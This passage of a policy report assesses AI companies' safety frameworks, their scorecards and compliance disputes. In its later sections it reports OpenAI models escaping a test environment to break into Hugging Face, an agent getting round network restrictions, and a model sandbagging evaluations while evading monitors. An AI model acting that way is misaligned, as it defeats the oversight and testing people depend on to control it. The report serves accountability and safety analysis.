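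Law can explain little of the initial spread. The twelfth company had published its framework months before the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025, and California's law followed that September. But the EU had passed its AI Act in 2024, so companies could expect some of these rules and may have seen a voluntary framework as useful preparation.

Legal deadlines probably had more effect on the revisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates the versions then in force to April 2025 for OpenAI, May for Anthropic, July for Meta, August for xAI and September for Google DeepMind. Meta's is dated four days after the EU published its code, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's came before it. All five companies were also releasing new models that year, which could have been reason enough to revise their policies. By mid-2026,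 the institute was linking another round of updates from the same five companies to approaching deadlines in America and Europe.

Most likely, Anthropic and METR supplied the design, and the Seoul promise gave most of the later adopters a deadline. The timing doesn't show whether governments would have asked for something similar if Anthropic had published nothing, or how many of the eight later publishers would have acted without being asked.

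### Which elements recur

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks. Its results, as of December 2025, are below.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
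| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Every company included the elements that constrain it least, such as overseeing its policy and revising it from time to time, but fewer specified when they would stop.

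The rarest element is a provision for testers to try hard to draw out a model's full capabilities. The capability thresholds depend on it, since a model may otherwise look safer than it is. Of the nine companies with such thresholds, Magic and xAI lack this provision.

Three companies published frameworks without capability thresholds. These may still comply with the Seoul text, which requires thresholds but lets signatories define them by the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, instead of by capability. Four frameworks give no conditions for halting development. These are harder to reconcile with the text, because signatories promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain.

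METR's table shows only whether an element is present, and two companies with the same element can promise very different things. Meta says it will stop development at its critical threshold, but a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that only matched what a rival already offered might never reach it. xAI has quantitative thresholds, which most of the others lack, but says only that it "may utilize" them.

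Companies agree more about which dangers to cover. Every framework except Cohere's includes biological or chemical weapons, and at least ten include cyberattacks. Half include the automation of AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA cover the manipulation of people's beliefs. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report, *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, describes a consensus forming around weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and says each member's framework covers at least two of these.

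### Traces of copying

Some resemblances are too specific to be accidental. Naver tests every three months or when performance increases sixfold, which looks like Anthropic's original schedule with a looser trigger than its fourfold one. G42's biological threshold concerns a person with only introductory biology experience, much like the student with one introductory course in OpenAI's 2023 framework. Microsoft grades capabilities low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels OpenAI used in 2023. OpenAI dropped the lower two soon after Microsoft published its framework. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels in name and function.

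It is not always clear who borrowed from whom. Meta uses criteria much like OpenAI's to decide which risks belong in its framework. The Frontier Model Forum, which both companies belong to, lists four similar features in its June 2025 report. Any of the three could have come up with the idea first, or staff from several companies could have developed it together.

Companies also copied ways of loosening their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a competitor clause, which lets a company change its safeguards in response to what rivals do. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had no such clause, but version 3.0, from September 2025, allowed the company to consider how much risk its model would add to the risk competitors' models already posed.

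### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, went further than checking whether an element was present. In a study released in December 2025 and updated since, its researchers scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, under four headings that count equally:

- Risk identification covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm.
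- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model had become too dangerous or a safeguard too weak.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, the evidence that they work, and monitoring after release.
- Risk governance covers who takes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the process, and what the company tells outsiders.

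The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion. A company got 10% for barely mentioning a topic, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for the highest standard the researchers thought possible. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

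| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
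| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of every company combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows what an imaginary company would score if it adopted every leading practice already used by at least one of the twelve companies. SaferAI took the highest score that any of them had earned on each of the 65 criteria, then added these up with the usual weights. The imaginary company would get 54%, three times the median.

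The gap is widest in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Anthropic has an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or deploy a model. A committee of OpenAI's board can review such decisions. G42 promises annual outside audits of whether it has followed its framework, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Most of the other companies have not adopted these practices. Eight of the twelve scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

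So many more companies have adopted the format than the best clauses. Some of the good clauses come from companies without the most capable models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Amazon, for example, wrote the most detailed account of how it protects model weights, at nearly three pages. The leading developers could learn from this, though a company with weaker models may also find it easy to make demanding promises because it does not expect to have to carry them out soon.

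Even the imaginary company would score well below full marks, because on some criteria no real company had done anything worth copying. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None stated what probability of a disaster of a given size it would consider unacceptable, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. SaferAI suggests that governance is weak because companies haven't adopted methods that banks and nuclear operators have long used, but that the methods AI developers need for risk analysis may not exist yet.

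The 54% figure assumes that the best clauses would work together, but some might not. For example, a company would have to choose between Naver's approach, which gives the final decision to the board or a committee, and OpenAI's, which gives it to the company's leadership and lets the board reverse it. SaferAI also acknowledges that a practice that suits one developer may not suit another. Still, most of the missing provisions, such as an external audit or a drill, would not conflict with anything the other companies have written.

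### Objections to the scores

SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and AI developers can fairly object that they fit AI poorly. The Frontier Model Forum lists several differences. A nuclear plant has one purpose, while a general-purpose model may have thousands, and the knowledge that helps a drug researcher can also help someone making a weapon. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from long records of component failures, but AI developers are trying to anticipate abilities that no model has yet shown. Aviation safety deals mostly with accidents, while much of the danger from AI comes from people who try to get around the safeguards.

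These differences make it unreasonable to expect a score of 100%, and SaferAI says it deliberately chose an aspirational standard. They are a weaker excuse for scoring below 54%. That figure still depends on SaferAI's choice of criteria, but every provision behind it comes from a document that an AI company has already published.

The marks also involve judgement, and small differences between companies mean little. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, using broader evidence such as safety research and the reports published with models. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-minus. All three put both companies far below full marks, but they disagree on the order. SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest. It helped write G42's framework, which it ranked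 third.

Preferring firm wording may penalise companies for being honest about uncertainty. If nobody knows which safeguard will work, a company that writes "we may" could be describing its position accurately. SaferAI accepts such wording in a document meant to help a company learn, but objects to it in one meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. Companies have presented their frameworks as both. Several governments now rely on the frameworks to hold companies to account, so vague wording does more harm than it did in 2023.

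The scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also out of date. Anthropic's score covers version 2.2 of its RSP, but METR now lists version 3.4. Google DeepMind has also replaced the version that SaferAI scored.

The most serious limitation is that SaferAI graded only what companies wrote. It gave credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model in time, and for promising an audit, whether or not the auditor was competent. A careless company with a well-written framework would therefore score higher than a cautious one that publishes little. As an example of how a framework can make a company look more careful than it is, SaferAI cites xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the customary report.

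## Do companies keep their published commitments?

On the most detailed count available, AI companies could publicly show that they had kept about half of the commitments they made to the White House in 2023. There is less evidence on whether companies follow the safety frameworks they wrote for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of this remained limited because most frameworks were recent, little information was public and there were no standardised external audits. The available evidence consists mainly of expert grades and disputed cases.

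### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The document lists eight promises, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

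Some promises are fairly specific, such as limiting access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it. Others are very loose. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to protecting children, but the text does not define how much of either would be enough.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether companies had done these things by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The promise about model weights became three questions: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it restricts access. With 16 companies, this made 480 scores. The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately,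 and the whole team discussed any disagreement.

The average company scored 52%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, with 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple had the lowest, 13%, though it signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for those that signed in September. The researchers suspect the commitments suited the July group's businesses better.

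| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

Companies that make no audio or images received the labelling points automatically, which raised the average, but the seven companies that do make them still averaged 84%. The 23% average for model weights comes from the study's detailed table, in which the software company Palantir has all three indicators. The study's abstract gives a lower average of 17%.

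Companies did best where disclosure also helped their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps sell them, but only five published safety evaluations. Seven documented internal red-teaming, and only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that theirs covered every risk the White House had listed.

The study counts only what companies disclose, so it treats an undisclosed safeguard as absent. This matters most for model weights, since a company may have good security reasons not to describe its defences. According to Wang and colleagues, only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A zero therefore means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may have kept its promise in private.

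The scores could also be too generous. The researchers did not check whether companies did what their documents described, and they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse. The true share of promises kept could therefore be higher or lower than 52%. The study also does not show how much of this work the companies would have done anyway.

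The result is also nearly two years old, and more than half of the safety frameworks appeared after its evidence was collected. More recently, in February 2025, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, had not fully met them. METR counted any company that had published a framework, so Meta passes its test but not the Midas Project's stricter one.

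### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode.

The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Most of it came from company documents, news reports and test results. The institute also sent a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Reviewers graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

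| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Meta was the only company whose grade rose, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers noted that it had carried out more evaluations and published a more detailed framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The panel criticised it for gaps in its testing and over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey.

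Small changes in grade may not reflect any change in conduct. OpenAI's score was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some companies' grades.

Mistral objected that the index did not suit its way of developing models, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a report by the news agency AFP carried by NDTV. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify. The objection may be fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral lacks the full safety framework it promised at Seoul.

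The index is a better guide to how seriously a company takes safety than to whether it keeps its commitments. A company can get a poor grade for promising little, even if it does everything it promised. The reviewers came closest to comparing promises with conduct in their review of how companies treat whistleblowers. They found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies, and they especially faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

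The reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. This leaves a gap in protection if a model is dangerous to use internally, even if all testing is finished before public release.

The index has much the same limitation as the White House study. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Nearly every framework includes a promise to protect model weights, but the institute did not try to assess how well companies do this because they disclose too little.

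### xAI's deadline and its honesty limit

xAI had promised at Seoul to publish its framework by February 2025, but it had only a draft by then. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as mostly placeholders and says a more complete version followed in August, six months late. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so this is an accuser's account, but METR also listed xAI's first document as a draft.

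According to Gallagher, the August version committed xAI not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding agent, since the agent can take actions as well as answer questions.

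xAI's explanation is not absurd. A test based on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to how a coding tool behaves. But if coding models were exempt, xAI could have written this into a framework it had published only a week earlier. The framework's "may utilize" wording also makes it harder to call the release a clear breach.

The consequences seem to have been mostly reputational. California's law requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks did not take effect until January 2026. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI's framework a D in its July index, and reviewers called the framework's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked them to decisions about release.

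### Google's Deep Think update

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, the company released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

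Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and reports no penalty for Google.

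The timing makes that inference plausible but does not prove it. Even if it is right, Google may have kept its promise, because the quoted passage requires that evaluations be done, not that Google publish them before release. Google met that requirement if the further tests took place and were adequate, but nobody outside the company could check this when the product came out, so people had to decide whether to believe Google.

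### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI has faced an allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that it released on 5 February 2026. This allegation is more serious because California law by then required OpenAI to follow its framework. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT Agent.

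According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had deployed safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced capabilities, and enforcement against abuse. Most of these safeguards protect against people misusing the model. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not implemented the safeguards against misalignment that its framework also requires at this level.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed with that assessment.

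Critics did not accept that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan or changed the plan before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. Under the law, a company may choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, but it must follow the plan and be honest about it.

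OpenAI stated its interpretation in the system card published with the model, so it did not invent the argument after the complaint. Its treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. It had no definitive evidence that the model had High cyber ability, but assumed that it did. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but concluded from substitute tests that the model lacked it. Assuming that the model had long-range autonomy would have triggered the safeguards that the critics said were missing.

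California's attorney general, who could enforce the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI and its critics disagree about what the framework required, and a court would have to settle that before imposing the substantial fines the law allows. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it at any time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They operated independently for days. Johnston argued that these models plainly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use that condition, as it had in February, to explain the absence of safeguards against misalignment.

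The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI should have halted development, as its framework requires at the Critical level. Several experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) thought the models had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer the question directly. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review involving external advisers.

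Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework supported a Critical rating, but he saw how OpenAI could dispute it. The definition refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack met that description. To qualify, a model might also have to break into the core of an operating system. Under that reading, a model could attack another company without human direction and still fall below Critical, the highest threshold.

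OpenAI's decision in August to pause some of its work over Astra was a sacrifice and counts in its favour. But the Critical rating the company confirmed late that month does not establish what the framework required in July.

California sued OpenAI over this case on 16 November 2026. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that, according to Bonta, OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it had strict controls and constant oversight.

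California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from practices the state considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

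The reported grounds are public nuisance and unfair competition. The state may therefore be able to win by showing that OpenAI's practices endangered people or that its public assurances were misleading, without having to show that a model met the company's definition of Critical.

### Why a breach is hard to prove

xAI's missed deadline is the clearest failure in these cases because anyone could compare the promised date with the publication date. The other disputes depend on what a phrase covers or on evidence that only the company has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) found the same problem in the frameworks generally, concluding that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them.

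In the White House study, the two scorers used the same indicators and looked for public evidence, yet they initially agreed on only 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail companies published. People with a stake in the result are likely to disagree more often.

Precise promises also make a company easier to criticise. xAI was criticised over its 50% limit partly because it had named a number and a test. A promise of "appropriate" honesty would have been much harder to fault. Unless someone rewards precision or penalises vagueness, a company that wants to avoid accusations has a reason to make vague promises.

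A company with good reasons for loose wording can still say in advance who will decide unclear cases and on what evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also praise a page on Anthropic's website that lists the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such a page lets outsiders check specific claims, though it doesn't prove that the actions were sufficient.

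A count of broken promises also leaves out promises that companies withdraw before they have to keep them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A company that revises its commitments in time can do something the old version would have forbidden and still comply with the new one.

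## Have the frameworks changed what their authors do?

A safety framework has changed what a company does only if the company took a step it would otherwise have skipped, delayed or done less well. A company can keep every promise in its framework without changing what it does, if it promised only what it already planned to do.

The clearest case of a framework changing a company's behavior is Anthropic's work in 2025 to stop people from using its models to make weapons. No law or public incident forced that work, so the company's policy is the most likely reason for its scale. OpenAI paused work several times in 2026, but mostly after incidents. Only the measures it took over its Astra model in August followed closely from its framework, and by then it also had legal reasons to keep to its published rules.

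### Anthropic's road to ASL-3

Anthropic had about twenty months to prepare the safeguards that its 2023 policy required for a model at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It activated them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

Karnofsky, who was by then working on the policy inside Anthropic, says the company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model's risk was low. It had not shown that the model was dangerous, and more than nine months later, despite running a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

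The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without something very like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

Karnofsky gives even more weight to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them up to date and make them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers who wanted exemptions or whose harmless work the classifiers had blocked. Companies that sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. The work involved departments with different managers and priorities, and people who disagreed about what was dangerous. Because the policy stated the goal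 publicly, the Responsible Scaling Officer could raise it with each of them and take part in any decision that might weaken the protection. Karnofsky thinks that otherwise only some teams would have made it a priority, leaving gaps for attackers.

Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, says that gathering the information in one place showed the company where its protections were weakest. The report continued to influence decisions after publication. When someone proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain it in the next update.

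Karnofsky claims that the policy got a large organisation to finish a difficult job, but he is unsure whether protection against this particular danger deserved so much of the company's effort.

### Mixed results on security

The policy also led Anthropic to spend more on security, but Karnofsky is less sure that it spent the money well. Much of the work went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Model weights are very large files, so this limit would make them slow to steal. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

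Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky says Anthropic would probably have met this easier standard even without the limits on outgoing data, which were its most prominent security project.

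### Pressure to find models safe

Karnofsky thinks the policy did harm when staff began preparing for the next levels. Anthropic had not described these in much detail, but people generally understood them to require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

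The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work faded. Staff could try ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline would not arrive soon.

If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its policy would oblige it to stop or slow down alone, at great commercial cost. Karnofsky says he therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but the pressure was one of his reasons for removing the implied promise to pause from the policy in February 2026.

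If he is right, a strict rule can distort the test that is supposed to trigger it. It also makes a framework's success harder to measure, because a company that never reports crossing its highest threshold may have safe models, or it may have an incentive not to test them too closely.

### How much an insider's account can prove

All of this comes from a senior employee who led the rewriting of the policy. His claim about distorted judgement supports the change he wanted, so he had a motive to stress it. It is also embarrassing for an AI company's employee to admit, which makes it somewhat more credible. His praise for the old policy's effect on misuse helps Anthropic's reputation but not his case for rewriting the policy.

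Outside evidence supports parts of his account. The timing fits, because Anthropic activated the protections before the European Union published its code of practice and before California passed its law. The protections also had a commercial cost, since the classifiers sometimes blocked paying customers who had done nothing wrong. A company usually needs a reason to accept that, and a public promise is a plausible one.

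SaferAI's high score for Anthropic covers only what the company wrote. Outside testers can measure how hard it is to get past Anthropic's classifiers, but not how good the classifiers would have been if the company had never published a policy. Anthropic's staff might have built something similar because they were worried about biological weapons, or because a disaster would have ruined the company.

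Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI provides only weak evidence that the frameworks changed what either company did. Two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with its own biological monitors and similar reasoning about incomplete evidence. The frameworks could explain the resemblance, since both called for such protection at about that level of ability. But both companies' models were also improving quickly at biology, and the companies might have reacted the same way without written rules.

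Comparing companies that publish frameworks with a developer that has none is less informative because the companies also differ in other ways. Mistral, for example, lets users download its models. A filter on Mistral's servers would not stop someone who runs the model on their own computer, so the lack of one would be weak evidence about the effect of having no framework.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

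OpenAI made more visible changes than Anthropic, and made them over about ten weeks. The order of events helps show what caused each change.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face during testing. The company halts some research and pauses part of its training for two weeks |
| End of July | OpenAI reportedly disbands its preparedness team, which it denies |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and pauses some work on it |
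| 18 August | OpenAI says it will rewrite its framework and that its largest planned training run is on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent gets round network restrictions during training |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models, then shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |

### The July pause

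Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra, so that finding was not the original reason for stopping. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused after the incident to strengthen its training systems. On OpenAI's own reading, the framework did not require a halt, because the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, only High in cybersecurity. Critics who believed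 the models had already reached Critical could argue that the framework required one, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

The company was less clear at the time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In a public statement the same day, OpenAI named the break-in as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. Both could be true if OpenAI had already planned some of the improvements, but even then the incident determined when it stopped work to make them.

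Even with its framework in place, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models its employees were using and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

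OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products used at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to this research. The framework may have contributed to that gap, because the only safeguard it requires during the development of a High model is stronger security.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. An incident explains this substantial change in conduct better than the framework does.

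### The Astra finding

There is stronger evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI's decisions in early August. OpenAI announced new restrictions on Astra within a day of deciding that it could not rule out Critical abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

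The details of the restrictions also suggest that the framework helped prompt them. The monitoring introduced after the break-in covered training and testing. For Astra alone, OpenAI added monitoring whenever the model used tools for any purpose, and OpenAI says this requirement dates from the finding of 7 August. It also applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra and to other work related to cybersecurity. Astra was not involved in the break-in, so OpenAI would have had less reason to single it out if it had been reacting only to that incident.

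These restrictions paused only part of the work on Astra. On 18 August a significant number of activities were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the secure systems first. Ten days later it restarted its largest run, which was for future versions of Astra. It released Astra itself on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first finding. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release, but without knowing its original schedule, outsiders cannot tell how long the framework delayed them.

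The release also shows where the framework had little effect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This behavior, called sandbagging, is only a Research Category, so it has no threshold that could block a release. OpenAI released the model with extra monitoring for customers who let it use tools, and promised more research.

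Astra is also relevant to Karnofsky's worry about distorted ratings. OpenAI gave its own model the highest rating in the framework, even though this brought delays and bad publicity. But the rating did not commit the company to a long halt, because OpenAI could decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough. A company may find it easier to admit that a model is dangerous when it can still release the model a month later. If the framework had required security against state-backed attackers, OpenAI might have felt the same pressure Karnofsky describes at Anthropic.

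OpenAI had other reasons to pause that August. Ignoring a Critical finding would have looked reckless only weeks after the break-in. OpenAI was also losing safety staff, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort and argued that more researchers would have left without it.

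The law may also have influenced OpenAI, because the Midas Project had recently accused it of breaking California's rule that developers must follow their own frameworks. OpenAI had good reason to avoid a second accusation, though it is unclear whether the requirement to halt at Critical was legally binding by August, since OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework goes beyond its legal duties in places.

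### The preparedness team

The same summer, OpenAI reorganised the staff who carried out its framework. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies this, but the newspaper did not withdraw the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

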